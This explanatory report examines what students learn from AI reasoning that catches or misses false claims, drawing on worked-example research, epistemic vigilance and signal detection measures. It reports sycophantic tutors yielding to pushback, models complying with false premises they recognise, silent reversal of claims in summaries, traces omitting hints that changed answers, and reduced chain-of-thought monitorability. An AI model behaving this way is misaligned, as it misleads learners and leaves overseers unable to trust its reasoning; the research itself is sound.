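# What students learn from seeing AI reasoning that flags or misses misleading information

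## What a student sees when an AI shows its reasoning

Many AI tutors and chatbots show students some of the working behind an answer. These products run on reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they reply. The extra steps make them better at mathematics, science problems and other work where a first guess is often wrong. A student can read the steps like worked solutions in a textbook, but no editor has checked them. The student may also give the AI misleading material, such as a false statement from a source, a loaded question or a mistake of their own. The AI may point out the problem in its steps or build on it. Few experiments have directly tested what students learn in each case, or whether they check the AI more carefully the next time. Most of the evidence comes from related research on worked examples, people who rely on automation,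 readers of AI explanations and AI tutors in schools.

Suppose a student reads on a web page that a price returns to where it began after rising 20% and then falling 20%. The claim is false, because a price of 100 rises to 120 and then falls by 20% of 120, which is 24, to 96. In general, a rise and a fall by the same proportion p multiply the price by (1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p², which is less than 1. The student gives the claim to an AI and asks what a customer pays after both changes, with 10% tax added.

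In its reasoning, one AI flags the source's mistake by noting that the second 20% applies to a larger amount than the first. It arrives at 96, or 105.60 with tax. Another AI misses the mistake. It starts from the claim that the changes cancel, puts the price at 100 and adds tax to get 110. Its tax calculation is correct, so a student who checks only that each line follows from the one before will find nothing wrong.

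### Traces, summaries and explanations after the fact

What students call "the AI's reasoning" can be several kinds of text. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text the model produces before its answer. A trace summary is a shortened version of that text, often written by a second model. An explanation after the answer justifies the finished answer and may not match how the model reached it.

Readers do not seem to notice how closely an explanation is connected to the model's own reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1 answer hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Different groups of 25 people then saw its answers with the full trace, with a summary by another model, or with a justification that a third model had written independently. When asked whether the text helped them understand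 how the AI had reached its answer, people said yes in 83% of cases for the independent justification, 64% for the summary and 56.5% for the trace. The groups were small, but the justification scored highest even though it had the weakest connection to how R1 reached its answer.

What a student sees depends first on which company makes the model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 they receive an empty field unless they ask. OpenAI also withholds GPT-6.2 Astra's raw reasoning from developers and supplies a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, says developers get only summaries. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, provides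 the chain of thought itself in a field next to the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

These rules apply to developers, and the companies' own chat apps may display something else. The rules still limit many tutoring products. A tutor that runs on Claude, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 3 through these channels cannot show a student the trace, because its developer never receives it. The student gets a summary or nothing, so a missing flag is hard to interpret. The model may have missed the false claim about the price, or it may have caught the mistake in a line that the summary left out. In the second case, the student sees the correct 96 but no warning about the source.

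Even a full trace may not show what produced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a loose relation between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer after it is correct, and influences that never appear in a trace can still affect a model. Some newer models also leave less reasoning for people to read. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking in a dense form that people cannot follow. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's safety card for the model, which reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that the visible reasoning has become a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

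### Four cases and three outcomes

When the AI flags the false claim and the student takes in the point, the student learns that the claim is wrong and why. A student who skims past the flag to the answer, 105.60, hands in correct work but may still believe that the two changes cancel. If the AI misses the false claim and the student notices it, the student learns that both the web page and the AI got it wrong. If neither notices it, the student ends up with the wrong answer, 110, and a false belief that two sources now seem to support.

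When the AI flags misleading information, the student's answer no longer shows whether the student would have checked it without help.

In these cases, a student could gain or lose knowledge of the subject, skill at finding errors, or the habit of checking a source unprompted. Studies that measure one of these can easily look like evidence about the others. A student who knows the subject understands that the second 20% applies to a different amount, and can solve a new problem without an AI. A student who is skilled at finding errors can find the mistake in a worked solution when a teacher says there may be one. A student who has the habit of checking reads that the changes cancel and stops to try it with a price of 100, even though nobody has mentioned mistakes and the student wants to finish the homework.

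Knowledge and skill at finding errors can develop separately because practising one is not practising the other. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, a theoretical paper on science education, Kubsch (2026) argues that a learner who evaluates a derivation practises telling sound steps from unsound ones, but not coming up with those steps unaided.

The gap between skill and habit is harder to see, because the usual ways of measuring the habit interfere with it. When researchers ask students to assess a text, they prompt the checking that should have come from habit. Kubsch calls this "checking on cue", and a student can be good at it and still accept the next confident answer without checking. Questionnaires don't solve the problem, because a student who didn't check has nothing to report. Palod and colleagues told participants to judge whether each AI answer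 was correct and paid them 25 cents for every right judgement. That is a sensible way to find out whether people can tell good answers from bad, but it doesn't show whether they would have checked without the instruction or the payment.

Kubsch proposes to hide the test inside ordinary schoolwork. The researcher would decide in advance which of the AI's outputs are right, plant errors that contradict what each student has already shown they know, and record whether the student objects during the task. Nobody has built this assessment yet. Kubsch concedes that it would be only as good as its estimate of what each student knows, and that students might realise they earn marks by checking.

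### Epistemic vigilance

Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of checking epistemic vigilance. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians don't fear colliding with strangers, but they keep track of where everyone is heading, mostly without awareness, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly. People can be similarly vigilant about a source (is this person competent and well-meaning?) or about what the source says.

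Psychologists disagree about how much people check claims by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if the mind accepts first and examines later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which the automatic acceptance disappeared when statements would be informative even if false. Homework may resemble the Hopi experiment, because a student who does not care what the customer pays has little reason to examine the first line of the AI's reasoning.

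Kubsch adapts the idea to AI and divides vigilance into three parts. The first is an automatic check of each incoming claim against whatever prior knowledge it brings to mind. Decent evidence supports this part, since readers slow down at statements that contradict what they know, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction. The second is the disposition to act on the signal from that check when confident, fluent text makes it tempting not to. The third is calibration, which means judging how much scrutiny each signal warrants. Students need enough scrutiny to catch errors, but not so much that they redo sound work and the AI saves them no time.

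How well this check works depends on what the student already knows. A student who can see that 20% of 120 is more than 20% of 100 can notice the error when an AI says that a 20% increase followed by a 20% decrease cancels out. A student who thinks of percentages as fixed amounts won't notice it, because the claim fits that belief, and may also doubt an AI that correctly says 100 becomes 96. Kubsch makes the general point that a misconception leads students to accept wrong claims and doubt right ones.

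Knowledge alone is not enough, though. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a ball bounces a little lower each time. The AI replies, in the language of the work-energy theorem, that gravity dissipates some of the ball's energy on the way up. In fact, the ball gets that energy back on the way down and loses energy when it deforms against the floor. The student senses that the answer doesn't quite fit but accepts it because it sounds like physics. More physics would not have helped this student, who already knew enough to be uneasy but lacked the disposition to question the answer.

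Kubsch considers an objection from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that people are quite hard to fool, and agrees that this holds between humans, where a confident speaker has a reputation to lose. A language model sounds just as confident but has no reputation to lose, so the cues that normally help people judge a source stop being informative, and the reader has to judge the content instead. Visible reasoning could make students either harder or easier to mislead. It gives them more content to check, and a line such as "the two changes cancel" is much easier to test than the answer "110" alone. But it also gives them more fluent prose, and Palod and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces persuade people because they resemble a human expert's working.

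Kubsch concludes from this account that, for people with adequate prior knowledge, vigilance is "the binding constraint on productive augmentation", meaning it determines whether working with an AI leaves them better off than working alone. On this view, skill with the tool, knowledge of how AI works and good instructional design matter only to the extent that they get the learner to evaluate what the AI says.

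The condition about prior knowledge could be a problem, because students use a tutor for things they don't yet know. Kubsch's answer is that checking takes "anchors, not answers", and the price example supports this. A student who can work out 20% of 120 can catch the mistake without knowing the rule about successive percentages. But this is an easy case, and how often beginners will know enough to catch a mistake is an open question.

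The evidence only partly supports the larger claim. Kubsch relies on studies in which students who let an AI do the work learned less. These studies support the idea that learning requires effortful processing, but none measured students' vigilance. Kubsch says that vigilance as a measured disposition remains untested, "above all in the regime where the AI is confidently wrong", which is the situation of a student reading AI reasoning that misses misleading information. A simpler theory, that engaged students learn more, could also explain the existing results. The two theories make different predictions about errors. An engaged but trusting student would think hard about the claim that the changes cancel and absorb it, while a vigilant one would catch the error. Kubsch accepts that the simpler theory should be preferred if vigilance predicts nothing beyond engagement.

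### Sensitivity and criterion

A student who accepts fewer wrong answers from an AI may have become a better judge, or may just have become harder to please. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It needs two numbers: H, the share of correct AI answers that a person accepts, and F, the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts. A function z then converts each share into standard units, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

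d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The first quantity, d', is sensitivity, or how well the person tells correct answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts both at the same rate has a d' of zero, whatever that rate is. The second, c, is the criterion, or how readily the person accepts answers of either kind. It is negative when the person leans towards accepting answers and positive when they lean towards rejecting them. In the invented figures below, a student might start in the first row and end up in any of the others.

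| Student | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| More trusting | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| More distrustful | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Better judge | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

The distrustful student accepts about half as many wrong answers as before, which would look like success in a study that counted only those. But this student now also rejects half of the correct answers, and d' has not changed. The trusting student would likewise seem to have improved if we counted only the correct answers accepted. Both students have changed their general attitude to the AI without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. d' rises only for the last student, who has improved at this.

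Plain accuracy can mislead in the same way, because it depends on how often the AI is right. If half of the AI's answers are correct, the trusting student judges 67% of them correctly, slightly fewer than the 69% at the start. If 95% are correct, the trusting student judges 82% correctly, up from 69%, with no gain in discernment. Leaning towards trust may be reasonable with a reliable tutor, but it doesn't help the student spot the one answer in twenty that is wrong.

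Kubsch also uses sensitivity and criterion to describe vigilance, but judges calibration by what the student had grounds to believe. The formulas instead compare the student's judgments with the truth. A student who accepts 110 because nothing they know contradicts it is calibrated by Kubsch's standard but still scores lower on the formulas. A low d' can therefore reflect either missing knowledge or careless reading, which is why Kubsch wants to plant only errors that the student knows enough to catch.

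These measures also require a fair amount of data. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each person judged four correct and four wrong answers. Anyone who accepted all four correct answers has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. With so few judgements per person, researchers have to pool judgements across people or apply a correction before they calculate d', and a pooled figure describes the group better than any one student.

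## When models catch misleading information and when they pass it on

A model can identify a claim as false and still not warn the student. It may complete the task without correcting the claim, or mention the problem only in reasoning that the student never sees. Whether the student gets a warning therefore depends on how the false information reaches the model and what the student asks for, as well as on whether the model can identify the information as false.

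### False premises

Some questions take something false for granted. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task with background, an output format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims presented alone, but only 10.0% of those inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which held up best, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

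The instruction about comments probably explains part of the drop, since a model that follows it won't flag the misleading information. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of each task, so the failure rate for a single request is probably lower than these figures. But students do write requests like this. For example, a student might say that the two price changes cancel out and ask for the final price with tax, "just the number", which excludes any correction from the answer.

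Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason models pass on misleading information. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the false words about the same low probability whether or not it went on to correct them. This alone doesn't prove that it had recognised an error, because a true but unfamiliar statement can be improbable too. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then added that difference to its internal states while it worked on tasks. Its correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%, although the procedure had taught it no new facts.

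Other models seem to miss the problem altogether. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on people's own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Three models of similar size did so in roughly 7% to 26% of cases.

One remedy is to tell the model to look for false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a trial of this with Llama-3.1-8B, on 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones. The model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case insisting that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Counting challenges to false premises as hits and challenges to sound questions as false alarms, d', which measures how well the model distinguished the two kinds of question, is only about 0.5. The instruction had mostly made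 the model quicker to object. When a separate detector chose which questions to challenge, the rates were 42% and 14%, which gives a d' of about 0.9. The detector was better at telling the questions apart but left most of the false premises unchallenged.

A model can also mislead a student by guessing when it lacks the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on the test in late October 2026. Even strong models have many chances to guess, since Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 67% of the questions correctly in Artificial Analysis' results. A low hallucination rate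 can simply mean that a model often declines to answer, though. The lowest rate in the same results, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't store many facts. The test also concerns gaps in a model's own knowledge, so a model that does well on it may still go along with a student's false claim.

An AI can also replace a false claim without saying so, which is neither a flag nor a miss. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were alike except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim as written about 99% of the time when it agreed with the claim, and 66.7% of the time when it didn't.

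On documents about health, science and social bias, Claude often refused to write the summary, which a student would notice. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of its summaries of false documents on these subjects, up from 6.2% before a training stage that teaches models which answers people prefer. A student who got such a summary of a misleading health page would read something true, but would not know that the page said the opposite and might well trust the page next time.

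### Mistaken students

Students often mention the answer they have in mind, and this can change the answer the model gives. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano) on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In the control condition, the student asked for the right answer. In the other conditions, the student either suggested one option ("Is it C?") or hesitated between two, which did not always include the correct one.

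GPT-4.1-nano answered 68% of questions correctly in the control condition. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right one. The model could therefore be right about 83% of the time for students who already knew the answer, but as little as 53% of the time for students who were mistaken. For GPT-4o the gap was only about 8 points. Arvin worries that such a tutor would speed up students who know the material and reinforce the misunderstandings of those who don't.

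The models had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to work through the problem or explain the student's mistake. None of them was a reasoning model. The experiment shows that a suggestion can change an answer, but it is weaker evidence of how a current AI tutor would respond in conversation.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, came closer to a tutoring session. Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In their test, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then pushes back. The researchers judged only the tutor's second reply, and counted it as a failure if it endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. A reply could be warm or cautious and still pass. GPT-5.2 failed in 14.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0%, but they gave way to different kinds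 of pressure:

| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used technical language from a more advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The real failure rates may be higher. Two AI judges, again GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the replies first, and GPT-5.2 passed all 322 of its own replies that were eventually classed as failures. The researchers settled the disagreements between the judges. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found failures in 10. If that small sample is typical, the overall rate would be about 23%. It is hard to tell a reply that corrects someone kindly from one that politely gives in, and a student who hopes to be right may find it even harder.

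### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a student calculates (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 to get 3, and then adds a minus sign "since there are negatives". The answer, −3, is correct, but the same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. An AI that checks only the student's answer to the first problem will approve the faulty method.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examined 20,964 student responses from the mathematics platform Eedi. Human raters had found flawed reasoning behind a right answer in about 1.6% of them. T5-small, a small model the researchers trained for the task, detected 57% of the 61 such cases in the test set. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall and detected 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 6% of the students whose reasoning was sound. Because sound reasoning is much more common, Gemini raised about 4.3 false alarms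 for every genuine detection.

In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) found that Gemma 4 26B detected 84% of the cases where a student reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, but wrongly flagged 18% of students with sound reasoning. In 1,000 responses, about 16 would have a right answer with flawed reasoning and about 600 a right answer with sound reasoning. Gemma would catch 13 of the 16 and wrongly flag 108 of the 600, or roughly eight students for every one it caught.

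For this reason, the researchers suggest that a tutor should ask a follow-up question before telling the student that anything is wrong. A student with sound reasoning loses little by explaining where the minus sign came from. Teachers can also prevent many of these cases when they write the questions. Two of the 15 questions produced 71% of the cases, because a common wrong method happened to give the right answer with the numbers used.

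The larger models' instructions warned them about right answers with flawed reasoning, an advantage that a tutor usually lacks. The models were "checking on cue", a phrase Kubsch uses for students. A student who asks "is −3 right?" gives the AI no such cue.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

A misleading hint can change the answer without appearing in the model's written reasoning, which leaves the student with no false step to check. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that information in the prompt can reach the answer through the written steps or affect it directly. In the second case, the steps may look sensible but don't show what decided the answer.

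Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the professor. When Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

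Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the scoring was probably more generous, so these percentages depend heavily on the method. The differences between hints may be more informative than the overall rates. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor. The professor hint more closely resembles a student telling a tutor what the teacher said.

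Young also compared the traces with the final answers. A keyword search, which is a rough measure, found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers, so a student who sees only the answer would miss about two-thirds of these mentions. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers.

Where a hint comes from also affects whether a model mentions it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails and notes. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to say in its trace that it was tailoring the answer if the information came from a tool than if it came from the user's message. These were preferences, not false facts, so the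 result may not carry over to misleading web pages. If it does, a tutor that looks things up would be least likely to mention the influence of sources the student hasn't read.

Hidden influences also occur outside artificial tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents unstated biases on ordinary questions with no planted hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That matters to researchers studying how a model works, but less to a student, who gets no warning from such a trace, faithful or not.

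Earlier research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. A false premise in a long calculation is therefore more likely to appear as a line the student can check. On a question the model could answer immediately, the trace may be little more than a justification.

### Errors in tutors' feedback

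To find out how often students meet errors in practice, researchers have to read what AI tutors told real students, because tests with planted mistakes don't measure this. At the University of Wollongong in Australia, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane built SmartTest, a GPT-4 chatbot for a criminal law course, and supplied it with model answers. They describe the 2023 trial in the university's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. When students worked on problem scenarios, such as whether an accused person was guilty of theft, between 40% and 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback. For short-answer questions, between 6% and 27% did.

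The researchers later replayed some of the failures with newer models, including GPT-4.5, and did not get consistently better feedback. This is a little surprising because SmartTest's replies varied even under identical conditions, so some of the failures should have disappeared on a second attempt by chance.

Errors looked much rarer in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), a study of GPT-4's feedback on a statistics mock exam at the University of Munich in January 2024. GPT-4 had the correct solutions, and 7% of its 2,389 pieces of feedback contained an error. But the two studies counted different things. If each message has a 7% chance of an error, and errors are independent, a conversation with eight messages has a 44% chance of containing at least one. Only 13 of the 38 tasks in the Munich study had no errors in their feedback, and the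 average student received more than two faulty pieces of feedback.

These errors mostly affected students who had made mistakes themselves. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with about 3% for correct ones. So the students who most needed the explanation were the most likely to get a bad one, and they were probably the least able to notice the errors.

The worst results come from a study of younger children. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, observed 23 pupils aged 9 to 13 in December 2025 as they built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. The tutor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, talked to them and could see their screens. There was an error to address in 603 of the tutor's turns, and it missed the error in 61.5% of them. It told one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. A mistake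 that stayed on the screen could count many times, but in 15 of the 23 sessions the tutor missed at least half of the errors.

In a pilot without children, a slightly older version of the model had missed only 15.7%. The researcher had worked in a quiet room and started each conversation by describing what was going wrong. The children mostly gave short replies to the tutor's questions, most often "yes". This suggests that the tutor relied on the user to report the problem, which is difficult for a beginner who hasn't noticed one. The children had also watched a video saying the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23 still thought its answers were always correct.

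All these tutors ran on models that are now old, so their error rates shouldn't be read as those of current systems. Trials of Google's LearnLM and of a GPT-4 tutor in Turkey, discussed later, also recorded how often the tutors were wrong.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from those that "silently" introduce wrong ideas. When GPT-4 rejected an answer of 0.30 euros because the solution said 30 cents, most students would have noticed the mistake. When it treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children in a household, its explanation still sounded like competent statistics. If better models eliminate the obvious errors first, students will meet fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder to recognise on average.

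As wrong answers become rarer, a larger share of a student's objections are false alarms, even if the errors and the student's judgment stay the same. The student in the first row of the earlier table rejects 69% of wrong answers and 31% of correct ones. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, 69% of this student's objections are justified. If 7% are wrong, only about 14% are justified, and if 1% are wrong, about 2%. With so few objections justified, the student could reasonably stop objecting, which is one route to what automation researchers call complacency, and would then accept the occasional wrong answer too.

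## What students learn from a sound worked solution

Correct AI reasoning is close to a worked example, which is a problem shown with its full, correct solution. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared studying worked examples with solving the same problems unaided, and beginners usually learn more from the examples. This research is the best reason to expect that seeing an AI's steps will help a student learn a subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the student will catch a later false claim.

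### Why studying a solution can work better than finding one

*From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* illustrates the effect with the equation (a + b)/c = d, which a student has to solve for a. A beginner who has no method has to search for one by comparing the equation with the goal, a on its own, and trying a move that might remove b or c. Subtracting b from both sides, for example, gives (a + b)/c − b = d − b, which is true but no closer to the goal. The student then has to remember the original equation, the goal and the failed move while choosing another.

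Psychologists call this kind of search means-ends analysis. Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, argued that it takes up a lot of working memory, the limited space in which people hold and combine information for a few seconds. That leaves too little for learning a schema, a stored pattern that lets an expert recognise a type of problem and know how to approach it. So a beginner can struggle to the right answer and still be hardly better prepared for the next equation.

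A worked example for solving (a + b)/c = d for a shows both sides being multiplied by c to get a + b = cd, then b being subtracted to get a = cd − b. Because the student doesn't have to find these steps, they can think about why the multiplication comes first. It does so because the division applies to the whole of a + b, and the student can apply this reasoning to other equations.

Similarly, in the price problem, a student who has to find the final price alone may see a 20% rise and a 20% fall, cancel them and move on to the tax. A worked solution puts 20% of 100 and 20% of 120 on neighbouring lines, where the difference is easy to see.

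Students still have to think about a worked solution to learn from it. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, randomly assigned 115 university students to work on six statistics problems with or without worked solutions. All the students had to write and justify an answer to each problem. Among those who began with little knowledge, part of the benefit of the examples seemed to come from better justifications, in which students connected a statistical concept to the details of the case. This is a correlation, since the researchers couldn't assign students to write good justifications, and an earlier study of 74 students had found no such link. But it fits the theory, which claims only that an example frees up working memory, whether the student then uses it to work out why a step is right or skips to the answer.

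### How much worked examples help

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies in 43 articles. The average effect was g = 0.48, so students who studied worked examples scored about half a standard deviation higher than students in the comparison groups. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, puts this at 18 percentile points, which would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 68% of it. The benefit was medium-sized both when students were learning something new and when they were practising what they had already learned.

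The results varied widely around this average. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues presented as a poster, the average effect was 0.43, but the 185 individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 were negative. Teachers who introduce worked examples can expect them to help, but can't predict by how much.

Adler's *Worked Examples* describes the typical experiment: some students alternate between studying examples and solving problems, others only solve problems, and then everyone takes a test. The students who alternate do better, but they have also practised solving problems. A student who pastes a homework question into a chatbot, reads the steps and hands in the answer gets the example without the practice, so we can't use the effect of 0.48 to estimate what that student learns.

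Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones. This result may not count against showing students a false claim and its correction, because the tests mostly measured how accurately students solved problems, and a lesson about a mistake may do more to help them recognise it. A separate meta-analysis of erroneous examples, discussed in the next section, found a small positive effect.

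Barbieri and colleagues found smaller benefits from worked examples in studies that also prompted students to explain the examples to themselves than in studies that didn't. This is surprising because many teachers ask students to explain each step of an example to themselves, and the findings of Bichler and colleagues suggest that good explanations help.

Other evidence favours prompting students to explain things to themselves. Bisra and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis pooled experiments that encouraged some students to do this. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), the average effect was 0.36 when students studied worked examples and 0.79 when they studied a text. The kind of prompt seemed to matter too. The effect was 0.87 when students had to work out what a concept meant and 0.42 when they had to justify something.

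Bisra and colleagues examined the effect of adding a prompt, while Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that had prompts with studies that didn't, and those studies may have differed in other ways. For example, students in experiments with incorrect examples often have to explain the mistake, so the two disappointing results could partly come from the same studies. It is too early to conclude that explaining a sound solution does harm. But students may not benefit when a tutor adds "explain why this step works" to every line, and a beginner may find the explanation as demanding as the search that the example was supposed to remove.

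### When examples stop helping

Teachers can withdraw the help gradually, which researchers call fading. A first example might show every step for a price of 100 that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The next, with changes of 10%, might give the price after the rise, 110, and leave the student to work out that the fall takes off 11, making the final price 99. A third might give only the starting price. The student takes over more of the solution as the schema develops, and finally solves a whole problem unaided.

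Fading examples makes sense because support that helps a beginner can hinder someone who knows more, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. A student who already has a method for successive percentages would get better practice from solving the problem than from reading another explanation, which adds little and takes attention to match with the method they know.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Students with little prior knowledge learned about 0.51 standard deviations more from teaching with a lot of support than from teaching with little, while students with more knowledge learned about 0.43 standard deviations more with little support. This reversal was strongest in higher education, and few of the studies involved primary schools.

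The evidence is less clear for worked examples in mathematics. Adler reports that Barbieri and colleagues found no consistent relationship between students' prior knowledge and how much they benefited, since some studies showed larger benefits for stronger students and others for weaker ones. Most of those articles dealt with middle-school algebra and geometry, where few students may be expert enough to show a reversal.

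Bichler and colleagues found something between the two. On a 26-point test, examples raised scores by about 1.4 points for students who began with little knowledge. For students who began with more, the estimated effect was −0.4 points, but the uncertainty range included a modest benefit. Even these stronger students had averaged only about 7 points before the lesson, so examples may lose much of their value well before students become experts.

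A chatbot that writes out every solution in full doesn't fade out steps as the student improves, unless the developer or the student asks it to. The steps that helped with the first percentage problem are still shown for the tenth, when the student would probably learn more by trying it alone.

### Models who make mistakes

Worked examples usually present a solution without showing any doubts about it. AI reasoning can show an AI accepting a claim, running into a contradiction and changing course. The closest research comes from psychologists who study how people learn by watching others. They distinguish a mastery model, a person who performs a task flawlessly from the start, from a coping model, a person who struggles at first and gradually improves. The terms come from therapy, where fearful clients watched other people overcome their fears.

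In *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors*, Schunk, Hanson and Cox (1987) tested a mastery version and a coping version of a video lesson on 80 children of about 9 to 12 who were behind in mathematics and could solve almost no fraction problems. Each child watched a 45-minute video in which a teacher explained how to add and subtract fractions and another child then solved problems at the board. In the mastery version, the child on screen got everything right and said things like "I'm good at these". In the coping version, the child hesitated and made mistakes, such as adding 1/4 and 2/4 to get 3/8. The teacher then asked a question, such as what to do when the denominators are the same. The child made fewer mistakes as the video went on, talked about paying attention and trying hard, and by the end performed like the child in the mastery version.

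All the children then had the same six training sessions. Those who had watched a coping model solved an average of 13.8 of the 31 test problems, compared with 8.6 for those who had watched a mastery model. They were also more confident that they could solve such problems (85.6 compared with 70.9, on a scale from 10 to 100). They had completed more problems in training too, with a higher proportion correct.

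It is tempting to conclude that the children learned from seeing mistakes and corrections. The second experiment, with another 80 children, makes that less certain, because some of them watched three different models instead of one:

| Children in the video | Problems solved (of 31) | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One coping model | 12.7 | 83.9 |
| Three coping models | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| One mastery model | 7.3 | 63.3 |
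| Three mastery models | 12.3 | 80.3 |

Watching three children who made no mistakes helped students about as much as watching one who struggled, so students didn't need to see mistakes to benefit. A child who has always failed at fractions may dismiss one successful classmate as clever but find it harder to dismiss three.

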